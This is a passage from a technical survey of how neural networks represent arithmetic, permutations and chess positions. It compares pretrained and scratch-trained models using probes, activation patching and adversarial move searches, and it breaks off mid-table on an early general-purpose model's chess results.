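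The explanation lies in the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits. Take 457,812 + 236,495 = 694,307. The network receives 457 and 812, then 236 and 495, and has to output 694 and 307. The last groups add to 1,307, so the network outputs 307 and carries 1. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the groups at one position and γᵢ is the carry (0 or 1), each output token is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

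The answers wrap around at 1,000, so a circle is a natural way to represent them, and periods of 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000 exactly. These networks also use the same embedding matrix for input and output, so training them to predict the right remainder directly changes the number embeddings.

A sum such as 312 + 405 = 717 fits into one token and never wraps around. The training data would look the same if numbers wrapped around at 1,111, or not at all, so it doesn't favour circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues used only questions of this kind, with sums of at most 520. Their finding that the scratch network had no Fourier features therefore holds for single-token addition, but their broader conclusion that pretraining is crucial for the mechanism doesn't extend to longer numbers.

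The nine-digit and three-digit tasks also differ in difficulty and in the variety of their data, so Fu and colleagues compared two tokenizers on the same six-digit task. The network developed the spikes and readable remainders when numbers were split into three-digit groups, but developed neither when most numbers were single tokens. This is a better test, although the second tokenizer needs up to a million embeddings and the network sees each one much less often.

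Wrapping around is not enough by itself to make a network learn remainders. In base 15, the network learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 it learned none of the expected remainders, even though the sums wrap around there too. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), which allows a network to split the problem into smaller independent ones. Sixteen can't be factored this way. This explanation fits the results, but three bases are little evidence for a general rule.

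### Why a spike is not enough

A spike alone does not show that a network represents remainders. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 without using a network, by counting how often each number appears in web text. These spikes presumably arise because people write round numbers more often.

Their theorem explains how spikes and remainders can come apart. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for N numbers starting from 0, and sort the numbers into T groups by their remainder after division by T. The strength of a wave with frequency ν in the embeddings comes from

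F_ν = (1/√N) · Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

and the total power at period T is

Φ_T = ‖F_{1/T}‖² + ‖F_{2/T}‖² + … + ‖F_{(T−1)/T}‖²

Φ_T/N equals the average squared distance between the groups' mean embeddings and the overall mean. A spike therefore shows that the groups have different means, but not how widely each group's members scatter around the group's mean.

The theorem has two parts. First, if Φ_T = 0, all the groups have the same average and a linear probe cannot separate them perfectly. The published claim that no linear probe can beat chance in this case is slightly too strong. If the even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2 and the odd ones 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0, but guessing "even" for negative values and "odd" for positive ones is right four times out of six. Second, Φ_T can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe does only marginally better than the 1/T expected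 from guessing.

The proof constructs such a case. Write each number as n = r + mT, where r is its remainder, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = A·r + B·m

Suppose there are 1,000 numbers, with T = 10 and A = 5. The number 108 then has r = 8 and m = 10. With B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, and those ending in 9 start at 45, so a linear probe can separate the last digits perfectly. With B = 31, 108 moves to position 350, between 111 at 346 and 112 at 351, and the last digits are mixed along the whole line. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so it now does little better than chance. Φ₁₀ is the same in both cases because it depends on A and not on B.

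This also happens in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing gets 0 and perfection 100%:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A transformer scored 85% on the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, stayed at chance. Its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but the scatter within its groups obscured the differences between them. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the LSTM's score to 39%.

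Given the theorem, the missing spikes in the scratch network's embeddings are good evidence that the last digits were not cleanly separable there. The spikes in the pretrained embeddings are much weaker evidence by themselves that the digits were separable. But Fu and colleagues' probes on both sizes of pretrained GPT-2 scored at least 98% for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, so the transplant did give the small network embeddings with readable remainders.

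### What web text contributes

To find out where the readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues pretrained the same transformer on altered versions of the web text, each lacking some of the information that a network could use to learn about numbers. The spikes appeared with every version, but the probe scores for the last digit varied widely.

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
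| Original | 85.4% |
| Network can connect at most 8 numbers at a time | 77.2% |
| Network can connect at most 2 numbers at a time | 53.0% |
| Network sees each number without any others | 45.0% |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced with a sequence of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0% |

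The words around a number matter. The network still reached 45.0% when each number appeared without any others, but only 28.8% when the numbers came from other documents and no longer fitted the surrounding words. Other numbers in the same passage and a longer context also help. No single source accounts for the full score, and the experiments don't identify which phrases or kinds of document carry the information.

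This is also a more controlled way to study transfer than comparing pretrained and random weights. The network trained on randomly replaced numbers learned English from the same documents, so it lacks only what the web text could have taught it about numbers. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned it on six-digit and nine-digit addition, it learned much more slowly than the network trained on the original text. Some of the delay may come from other missing knowledge, such as the order of the numbers, which random replacement also removes.

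For these longer sums, then, pretraining gives a network a head start on features that enough addition training would produce anyway. For sums that fit into a single token, pretraining can, as it did for GPT-2, supply features that addition training may never produce.

It is not known how closely the number features learned from web text match those learned from addition alone. Štefánik and colleagues compared number embeddings from eight web-trained models in the Llama, OLMo and Phi families and found the same dominant frequencies and similar distances between numbers. The similarity was much greater than for randomly chosen tokens. But a network trained only on nine-digit addition might arrange the same remainders differently. To test this, one could transplant its embeddings into a fresh network, train that network on single-token sums, and compare it with one given embeddings from a web-trained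 model.

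## Permutations: two algorithms, with and without pretraining

In most synthetic worlds, unlike in addition, order matters. Reshuffling a row of objects is a simple example. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers on this task many times, from both pretrained and random weights, and worked out which algorithm each network had learned. Because it compares algorithms, their study addresses the strongest sense of "the same representation".

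### The task

A permutation reorders objects and can be written as a string of digits showing where each one goes. In 42315, the object in position 1 goes to position 4, and the object in position 2 stays where it is. Applied to ABCDE, this permutation swaps A and D and gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 next moves the third object to position 5, the fourth to position 3 and the fifth to position 4, which gives DBAEC. The single permutation 32514 has the same effect as the two together, since A ends up in position 3, B in 2, C in 5, D in 1 and E in 4. Applying the two permutations in the opposite order gives EBDAC.

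The network reads 100 permutations and, after each one, predicts the single permutation equivalent to applying all of them so far. There are 6 possible answers with three objects and 120 with five. Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned only from moves, these networks train directly on the correct state at every step.

The task can stand in for many others because, as David Barrington proved in the 1980s, any problem in the class NC¹ can be rewritten as tracking five or more permuted objects. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, such as simulating a finite-state machine or evaluating a nested true-or-false expression. Tracking three objects is a less general problem, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve. The theorem doesn't show that a network would use the same mechanism for a board game or a story as for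 permutations, and Li, Guo and Andreas leave that question open.

### Four candidate algorithms

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it matters how many layers an algorithm needs.

The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation at each layer, so it would need about 100 layers for 100 permutations. Pythia-160M, the model used in most of the experiments, has 12 layers.

The parallel algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. With three objects, it can do this by working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even and counting rotations modulo 3. The direction of each rotation depends on the swaps before it.

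The associative algorithm relies on the fact that permutations can be grouped freely as long as their order stays the same, so a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). At the first layer, each position combines its own permutation with the one before it. At the second, it combines this pair with the preceding pair, which covers four permutations. After layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2ˡ permutations:

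h(t, l) = a(t − 2ˡ + 1) · … · a(t)

Doubling the sequence length therefore takes only one more layer. For n permutations, the algorithm needs log₂ n layers, rounded up, so a sequence of 100 needs 7. In the middle layers, most positions hold the combined effect of only the most recent moves, so they don't yet represent the current order of the objects.

The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the product, which rules out half of the possible answers. A permutation's parity is whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps. For example, 42315 takes one swap and is odd, while 12534 takes two and is even. Their product must therefore be odd. To find the parity of a long sequence, a network only has to count the odd permutations, which takes a few layers. It then finds the right answer among the remaining half by combining longer and longer stretches of the sequence, as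 in the associative algorithm.

Parity is a natural shortcut because it doesn't depend on the order of the permutations. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves a general theorem about what a network can work out from only the number of times each input occurs. When the inputs are drawn from all the permutations of three or more objects, and the sequence contains at least three permutations, the theorem implies that parity is the only exact information about the result that these counts always give.

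To tell the algorithms apart, Li, Guo and Andreas trained linear probes at each layer to read the current order and its parity. They also used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. As the network processed one sequence, they replaced one layer's activations, from the start up to some position, with those from the other sequence. If the network then gave the other sequence's answer, the replaced activations still carried the relevant information about the first permutation. Repeating this at every layer shows how quickly the information moves along the sequence.

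| Algorithm | Positions to replace, from layer to layer | Probe for the current order | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more per layer | Works for one more position per layer | No earlier than the order |
| Parallel | All of them after a fixed layer | Perfect after a fixed layer | Perfect after a fixed layer |
| Associative | Twice as many per layer | Works for twice as many positions per layer | No earlier than the order |
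| Parity-associative | Associative pattern if both answers have the same parity, parallel pattern otherwise | Works for twice as many positions per layer | Perfect after a few layers |

### What the networks learned

Li, Guo and Andreas consistently found the patterns of either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm in GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, with and without pretraining. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, just as Tang and colleagues found none in the boxes task. They also found no evidence of the purely parallel algorithm, even with three objects, where it would work. A network must show these patterns if it runs the corresponding algorithm, but could also show them without running it. The published breakdown includes a category for networks that fit neither type.

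Attention patterns support the distinction between the two algorithms. In parity-associative networks, some early heads attend mainly to odd permutations, as expected if these networks count them. In one such network for three objects, the head with the clearest pattern gave significantly more attention to odd permutations at 90.1% of sequence lengths. The highest figure for any head in an associative network was 3.3%. With five objects, the figures were 83.6% and 5.9%.

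Networks of the same type can arrange their activations differently. In parity-associative networks for three objects, the activations for the six orders form a triangular prism, with the odd orders at one end and the even orders at the other. Each odd order sits opposite an even one, but the pairing varied between networks. Parity was linearly readable at the last layer in some associative networks but not in others. A parity probe at that layer alone could therefore give different results for two networks that use the same algorithm, or the same result for two that use different algorithms.

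The algorithms also differ on long sequences. Both types of network are almost perfect up to some length and then get much worse. Associative networks lose track of the order and its parity at the same length, while parity-associative networks keep track of parity beyond the length at which they lose the order. Associative networks generally handle longer sequences and tend to learn faster. Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, and all five mastered sequences of 25. Two became associative and three parity-associative, and only the associative ones could then handle sequences of 50 without further training.

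Zhang and Li measured what a network still gets right when it can no longer track the exact order. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch and tested them on positions 17 to 100. With three objects, one network got the parity right 99.9% of the time and the exact order 33.4% of the time, which matches guessing among the three orders with the right parity. With five objects, another got the parity right 99.97% of the time and the exact order 1.67% of the time, which again matches guessing among the 60 orders with the right parity. With inputs restricted to the 12 even permutations of four objects, the network used a different shortcut, narrowing the answer to the right group of four and guessing within it.

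Transformers also may not implement the associative algorithm exactly. That algorithm would use the same combining step for sequences of every length, but results on permutations of five objects in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggest that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each length.

### The effect of pretraining

To find out what determines which algorithm a model learns, Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes from both pretrained and random weights, with up to 12 different orderings of the training data. After 10,000 training steps, they classified each model by whether it stopped getting parity and order right at the same sequence length.

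GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when pretrained and the parity-associative one when trained from scratch. Model size made little difference.

Li, Guo and Andreas got the same shift without any web text. They generated documents from the six permutations of three objects, treated as arbitrary words. Each document mixed a few "topics", and each topic made some words more common than others. Randomly initialized GPT-2 and Pythia models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm. The same happened with a second set of topics, but when the documents were uniformly random, the proportions did not change. The shift in pretrained Pythia therefore may not show that web text had already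 taught the model to combine a series of changes, though its training corpus contains code, which seemed to help with tracking objects in boxes.

The topic documents contain information about which words occur together, but not about word order or how permutations combine. Pretraining can therefore affect which state-tracking algorithm a network learns later, even if the network learns nothing about state tracking during pretraining. The reason for this effect is unknown. The network may learn from the topic documents to gather information from the whole document in a way that makes counting odd permutations harder to learn, but nobody has tested this.

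Randomly initialized GPT-2 and Pythia models learned the parity-associative algorithm if they were first trained briefly to predict only whether the result was odd or even. So did pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have tended towards the associative algorithm. Gradually lengthening the sequences had no obvious effect on which algorithm the models learned.

### How many runs a comparison needs

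Li, Guo and Andreas found that runs differing only in the order of the training data could learn different algorithms. Learning to add also depended on the seed. Comparing one pretrained network with one randomly initialized network is therefore unreliable. If both starting points lead to each algorithm half the time, as they roughly do for GPT-2, the two runs will learn different algorithms in half of such comparisons, even though pretraining has no effect.

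Zhang and Li repeated the three-object experiment, and their results show how misleading a few runs can be. When they trained Pythia-160M from scratch with three seeds, two networks looked associative and one learned parity first. When they used eight new seeds, seven networks learned parity first, which agrees with the tendency that Li, Guo and Andreas reported. Their single pretrained run looked associative, so the first three seeds alone would have suggested that pretraining makes little difference and that networks starting from random weights tend to learn the associative algorithm.

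Results differed again in two exploratory runs with the smaller Pythia-70M. After 10,000 steps, the network trained from scratch tracked parity reliably for 90 positions and the exact order for 8, while the pretrained network lost track of both after 7. Taken alone, these runs would suggest that pretraining slows learning.

Even three runs from each starting point would give only weak evidence. If all three pretrained networks learned the associative algorithm and all three scratch networks learned the parity-associative one, the split could still be due to chance. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six networks are associative, and 2 of them separate the starting points perfectly, so a split this clean would occur by chance 10% of the time. With five runs of each, only 2 of 252 ways do, and the probability falls below 1%. Detecting a weaker tendency, such as associative solutions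 in 80% of runs from one starting point and 40% from the other, would take many more runs.

The results for five objects are harder to compare. Zhang and Li trained small networks from scratch at three depths, using 36 pairs of seeds at each depth, one for the initial weights and one for the order of the data. At each depth, between 28 and 33 of the 36 networks learned parity first and the rest made no progress, and none looked associative. Li, Guo and Andreas found associative networks for five objects, but their default model was a pretrained and much larger Pythia. Pretraining could explain the difference, but so could model size or the training data. Li, Guo and Andreas repeated a fixed set of sequences 20 times, while Zhang and Li generated new sequences throughout training.

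Repeated fine-tuning runs of the same model share its pretraining seed, so they can't show whether the result depends on that seed. The agreement between different sizes of Pythia is some evidence that it doesn't, because each size was pretrained separately. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that each Pythia model it used also exists in nine versions pretrained with different random seeds. Fine-tuning each version several times would be a more direct test of whether the preference for the associative algorithm comes from pretraining in general or varies from one pretraining run to another.

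## Chess models trained from scratch and chess models fine-tuned from web text

A chess record lists only the moves, so a network has to infer the position from them, unlike in the permutation task. Researchers have both trained chess networks from random weights and fine-tuned web-pretrained models on chess. They have mostly used the two approaches to study different questions, often with different inputs, so the results are harder to compare than they look.

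### Locating pieces from the moves alone

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a model with the smallest GPT-2's architecture from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games. They wrote each move as its starting and ending squares, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5.

With this notation, the researchers can test the network without training a probe. They enter the moves so far, add "f1", and look at which square the network predicts next. Suppose f1 holds a white bishop and g2 a white pawn. Predicting g1 would be wrong because a bishop can't move sideways, and predicting g2 would be wrong because the pawn is already there.

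For a more direct test, they trained other networks with the letter of the moving piece added to a random 15% to 25% of the moves. They could then add "N", for knight, after the moves of a new game and check whether the network gave a square with a knight on it. The table shows results for positions 51 to 100 moves into a game.

| Training games | Correct square for a piece | Legal destination for a piece |
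|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% |

The second column shows results for networks trained with piece letters, and the third for networks trained without them. With 15,000 games, adding the letters raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 200,000 games, it made no real difference. Hints about the board evidently help when games are scarce, but a network with enough games can do without them.

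Toshniwal and colleagues also found that the best network size depends on the amount of training data. A network with twice as many layers as the standard one did worse when trained on 15,000 games (67.8% legal destinations) and slightly better when trained on 200,000 (98.2%). This complicates comparisons between small networks trained from scratch and large fine-tuned ones.

The networks also did better with access to the whole game. When each layer could attend to only the last 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, the share of predicted destinations that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games. A network that updated the board after every move would have little need for the early moves. The drop fits better with a network that recomputes the position from the list of moves, like network B in the lift example, although it doesn't prove that the networks do this.

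### A readable board and an estimate of skill

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines the internals of two such networks. The larger, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, started from random weights and trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, reading standard game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal. All 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

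Karvonen measured its strength against Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels. The lowest, level 0, plays at about 1300 Elo. In the Elo system, a player rated R should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R)/400))

points per game against an opponent rated R_opp, with a draw worth half a point. The network scored 64%, which corresponds to a rating about 100 points above the opponent's, or roughly 1400. That is the level of a decent amateur.

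Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing between an empty square and the six kinds of piece on each side. Probes on a network with random weights identified 74.7%, which is high because many squares are easy to guess. As in Othello, the probes worked best when the labels showed whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Karvonen tested whether the network uses this board by picking a piece the network was about to move and subtracting that piece's probe vector from the network's activations, leaving the game record unchanged. If the network relied on the encoded board, it should then move as if the piece were gone. Over 5,000 positions, the share of moves that would be legal without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also blurred the encoding of other pieces, and some of the new moves would have been illegal on the real board.

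The network also encoded the players' skill. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when applied to the random network. This makes sense for a network trained to predict human moves, since strong and weak players choose different moves.

Karvonen then used the difference between average activations in strong and weak players' games as a skill vector. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network scored 16.7% against Stockfish level 0. Adding the skill vector raised this to 43.2%. The network probably predicted weak moves because the random openings resembled weak players' games. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill.

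This result shows that playing strength can be a misleading way to compare world representations. A network can encode the board accurately and still play badly because it is imitating bad players. If a fine-tuned model beats one trained from scratch, it may have trained on better games rather than learned to represent the board more accurately.

### Fine-tuning on game records

According to Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, he was intrigued that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess and first looked at fine-tuning open models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. He gave this up almost at once because of the cost of renting GPUs. That cost is part of the reason the best-known study of how a chess language model represents the board used a model trained from scratch.

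He did fine-tune the much smaller GPT-2 on an equal mix of web text and chess games. It learned to play chess and could still write plausible text. This is close to the model one would want to probe, but the post reports no probes and only suggests studying the model in future work.

Four years earlier, in *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) had fine-tuned a web-pretrained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on 2.8 million game records. The model reproduced well-known openings, but about 10% of its moves were illegal, so they used a chess program to filter these out when people played against the model. They did not measure its playing strength. Their figure of 2,637 Elo describes the level of play that the generated records imitate.

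*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (Junkin and Nathanson, 2025) later reports that this model lost every game to Stockfish level 0 because of repeated illegal moves. In these tests, a model forfeited after six illegal moves in a row. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of being illegal, six in a row would happen about once in a million times. The errors must therefore cluster in certain positions where the model fails almost every time, which an average legality rate does not show.

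Comparing these two models can't isolate the effect of pretraining. The network from Toshniwal and colleagues, trained from scratch, reached 97.7% legal destinations with 200,000 games, and the pretrained GPT-2 scored lower despite being several times larger and having 14 times as many games. But the test for the smaller network supplied the starting square, which makes a legal answer easier. Its tokenizer also had one token per square, while GPT-2 had to use its own tokenizer, which was made for English. Junkin and Nathanson blame GPT-2's result on the tokenizer, a short training run and an unstable loss curve.

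### When the input already contains the board

Later fine-tuned models have mostly learned from positions instead of moves. A common notation describes the board row by row from the top, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, it reads:

r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R

The sixth group, 5N2, stands for five empty squares, a white knight and two more empty squares. A model that receives this text can read from it that the knight is on f3, while a model that receives only the moves has to work this out by combining them, including any later move that moves or captures the knight.

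Junkin and Nathanson express the difference as a composition of functions. Let G be the function that turns a list of moves m₁, …, mₜ into a board, and f the function that chooses a move from a board. A network trained on game records has to learn

f(G(m₁, …, mₜ))

while a network trained on positions only has to learn f. During a game, an ordinary chess program carries out G by updating the position after each move and giving the model the new text. A position-trained model can therefore play brilliantly without doing any state tracking. Its illegal moves have a different meaning too, since they can only come from misreading the text or misapplying the rules, never from losing track of a piece.

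Probes would not settle the matter, because the board is already in the input.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a web-pretrained model, on positions paired with Stockfish's best move. They collected more than 20 billion tokens of chess data. The resulting model, ChessLLM, chose a legal move on the first try over 90% of the time in real games. In tests of playing strength, they allowed it up to ten tries per move.

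ChessLLM's reported rating of 1788 is hard to reconcile with its match results. Against Stockfish level 2, with a reported rating between 1570 and 1720, it won 30 games, drew 1 and lost 69. By the formula above, a score of 30.5% implies a rating about 140 points below the opponent's, or roughly 1430 to 1580. Its results against levels 0 and 1 also imply ratings no higher than about 1630. Against level 0 it scored 66%, almost the same as Karvonen's much smaller network, though the two studies ran Stockfish with different settings.

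Junkin and Nathanson got much stronger play from a web-pretrained Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on positions from a collection of 15 billion, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. It reached 2630 Elo against Stockfish, and 99.9% of its moves were legal. But the prompt listed every legal move, so the model only had to choose one. They also trained two identical networks of Karvonen's design from scratch, one on positions and one on game records.

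| Model | Starting weights | Input | Training data | Legal moves | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 50M | Random | Moves | 16 million games | 99.8% | 64% against Stockfish level 0 |
| Noever and colleagues, 774M | Web-pretrained | Moves | 2.8 million games | About 90% | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3B | Web-pretrained | Position | Over 20 billion tokens | Over 90% on first try | 66% against Stockfish level 0, up to ten tries |
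| Junkin and Nathanson, moves | Random | Moves | About 1 billion games | Nearly 100% | 2000 as White, 1301 overall |
| Junkin and Nathanson, positions | Random | Position | From 15 billion positions | Nearly 100% | 2680 |
| Junkin and Nathanson, Llama | Web-pretrained | Position and legal moves | From 15 billion positions | 99.9% | 2630 |

It would be a mistake to credit web pretraining with the gap between 2630 for Llama and 2000 for the network trained on moves. The network trained from scratch on positions did slightly better than Llama. (The moves network also lost every game as Black, because its training games always had a full-strength engine playing White.)

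The last two rows come closest to comparing pretraining with training from scratch, and they show no advantage for pretraining, as the transfer law would predict when data is abundant. The comparison is loose because Llama was far larger and had the list of legal moves, while the scratch network could attend to the whole position in both directions, and each result comes from a single run. Llama also failed to learn with its own tokenizer, which merged neighbouring pieces such as "pk" into one token, so Junkin and Nathanson had to make it read one character at a time.

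None of these studies probes a fine-tuned chess model for the board position and compares the results with those from a network of the same size trained from scratch. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark that trains networks to predict the complete position after every move, contrasts its approach with two earlier ones. Researchers using those approaches either train a network on next moves and probe it for the board or prompt a pretrained model to write out the final position, and neither approach compares pretrained models with models trained from scratch.

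The experiment missing for Othello is therefore missing for chess too, but it looks feasible. The smallest version of GPT-2 has public pretrained weights, and networks with the same architecture have already learned chess starting from random weights. Training one pair of networks with a new token for every square and another pair with GPT-2's tokenizer would also show how much the choice of tokens matters.

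### Opponents that look for illegal moves

A network that makes legal moves more than 99.9% of the time can still have large faults in how it handles the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. Nobody can check every sequence, but one counterexample disproves soundness, so they built opponents that search for one.

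They trained 24 networks from random weights, using GPT-2's smallest architecture, on six sets of games with four training objectives. Each network then played Black from 1,000 openings taken from its training data, always choosing its most probable move. The opponent made only legal moves and won if the network answered with an illegal one.

The strongest opponent looks one step ahead. For each of its legal moves, it checks how much probability the network would assign to the most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. For comparison, another opponent plays random legal moves.

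None of the networks was sound. The networks trained on the largest sets picked legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Yet the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, and in just under 40% of games against the one trained on 16 million human games from Lichess.

The table shows how often the random opponent succeeded against networks trained with two of the objectives. One is ordinary next-token prediction. The other trains the network to give every legal move the same probability, so that it learns the rules instead of the players' preferences.

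| Training games | Next-token prediction | Even spread over legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 87.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 82.3% | 99.4% |
| 8 million played by engines | 14.9% | 91.3% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 10.7% | 91.4% |

More data consistently helped. The right-hand column makes the even-spread objective look much worse than it is, because games in the experiment could continue past 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Many networks trained with this objective were fairly reliable up to that length and then collapsed. Within 150 moves, those trained on random games were often harder to force into errors than their next-token counterparts. But the collapse suggests that these networks had not learned to represent the board in games of any length.

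The good results for engine and Lichess games are also partly misleading, because a network that imitates competent players tends to steer the game towards familiar positions, where it makes few mistakes. When Balogh and Jelasity began games with random legal moves absent from the Lichess data, the strongest opponent's success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 such moves and 86.4% after 60.

They also tested whether the networks use the board that a linear probe reads from them. An opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was poor at forcing illegal moves. When it did force one from the Lichess network trained on next tokens, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 19% of cases, so a mistaken board, at least as the probe reads it, explains few of the errors. Training the probe together with the network made little difference to soundness.

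They conclude that in most of the networks the extracted board has no causal role in choosing moves, but they probed only the last layer. Karvonen's edits made his network play as if a piece had disappeared, yet editing the last layer alone had little effect. In his eight-layer network, editing only the best layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, while editing only the last made 42.5% legal, compared with 41.0% without any edit. By the last layer, the network has probably already used the board to choose its move. The two results are therefore compatible, and finding no causal role in the last layer is only weak evidence about the middle layers.

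Balogh and Jelasity did not test any web-pretrained models. Their method would suit a comparison between fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch, since it needs only move probabilities and doesn't depend on where or how a network stores the board. If web pretraining gave a network a more general way to track state, the fine-tuned version should perform better in unfamiliar positions, even if both performed equally well in ordinary games.

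### A pretraining stage with known contents

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled what their networks learned before fine-tuning, as Jain and colleagues did in their letter-counting experiments. The researchers used only chess at every training stage. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from a corpus of 54 billion tokens.

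They then fine-tuned the networks on puzzles. Each example contained several possible continuations of the game, generated by a network from the first stage, followed by the correct solution. This format was meant to resemble a language model's written reasoning, but in chess moves instead of English. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the network only if it got every move of a puzzle right.

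The quality of pretraining largely determined the final results. Over the range they studied, the share of puzzles solved on the first try followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- L is the network's loss on held-out human games after pretraining, and f(L) rises as the loss falls.
- C is the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount.
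- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The function g gives the improvement from ten times as much reinforcement learning, and depends more on T than on N.

More pretraining gave the networks a better starting level and made them improve faster. Reinforcement learning raised first-try success, but for the larger networks it hardly changed how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. More pretraining often raised that rate more.

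Shen and colleagues also tracked individual moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the network already preferred. Later training can therefore bring out behaviour that was almost absent before, so it is risky to judge what a pretrained model has learned by looking only at its most likely answers.

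The drawback of this control is that the first stage contains no English. The experiment shows how later chess training builds on earlier chess training, whereas a web-pretrained model has to apply to chess what it learned from mostly unrelated text. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pretrained a language model mainly on mathematical text and then trained it on mathematics problems, but those stages also shared a subject. They did not probe any of the networks for a representation of the board.

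Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train web-pretrained models on games. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) applies it to chess, and Nagar and Tan applied it to noughts and crosses. In Nagar and Tan's best model, a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, boards with similar patterns along a row, column or diagonal already formed groups in the activations before any training on the game. The groups remained after training, and a linear probe for the patterns scored 0.861 before and 0.856 after, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The starting model had been through both web pretraining and instruction tuning, so either could have produced the patterns. They are not evidence that the model tracks the board, because the prompt contained it. Nagar and Tan also traced the choice of move to a late layer by taking pairs of boards with different best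 moves and replacing one board's activations with the other's. With the replacement at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without it. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

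## Chess ability in general-purpose language models

Some general-purpose language models can play chess without any fine-tuning on it. They seem to belong in the lower left cell of the two-by-two table, which is for web-pretrained models with no training on the synthetic world, but that depends on what their pretraining data contained.

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues the text it receives instead of replying in a chat. Users soon discovered that it could play chess. Nicholas Carlini (2023), a computer scientist and casual chess player, reported that it could beat him, whereas GPT-4 could not get through a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

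### How well gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played

Early estimates on Twitter, including one from an OpenAI employee, put the model at around 1800 Elo. To check them, Acher ran several hundred games on a budget of $100 (*Debunking the Chessboard*, 2023). His program gave the model the header of a game record for an invented world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, followed by the moves so far. Whatever the model wrote next counted as its move. The table shows the results of this model and three other OpenAI models against Stockfish, set to levels between about 1300 and 2000 Elo.

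| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
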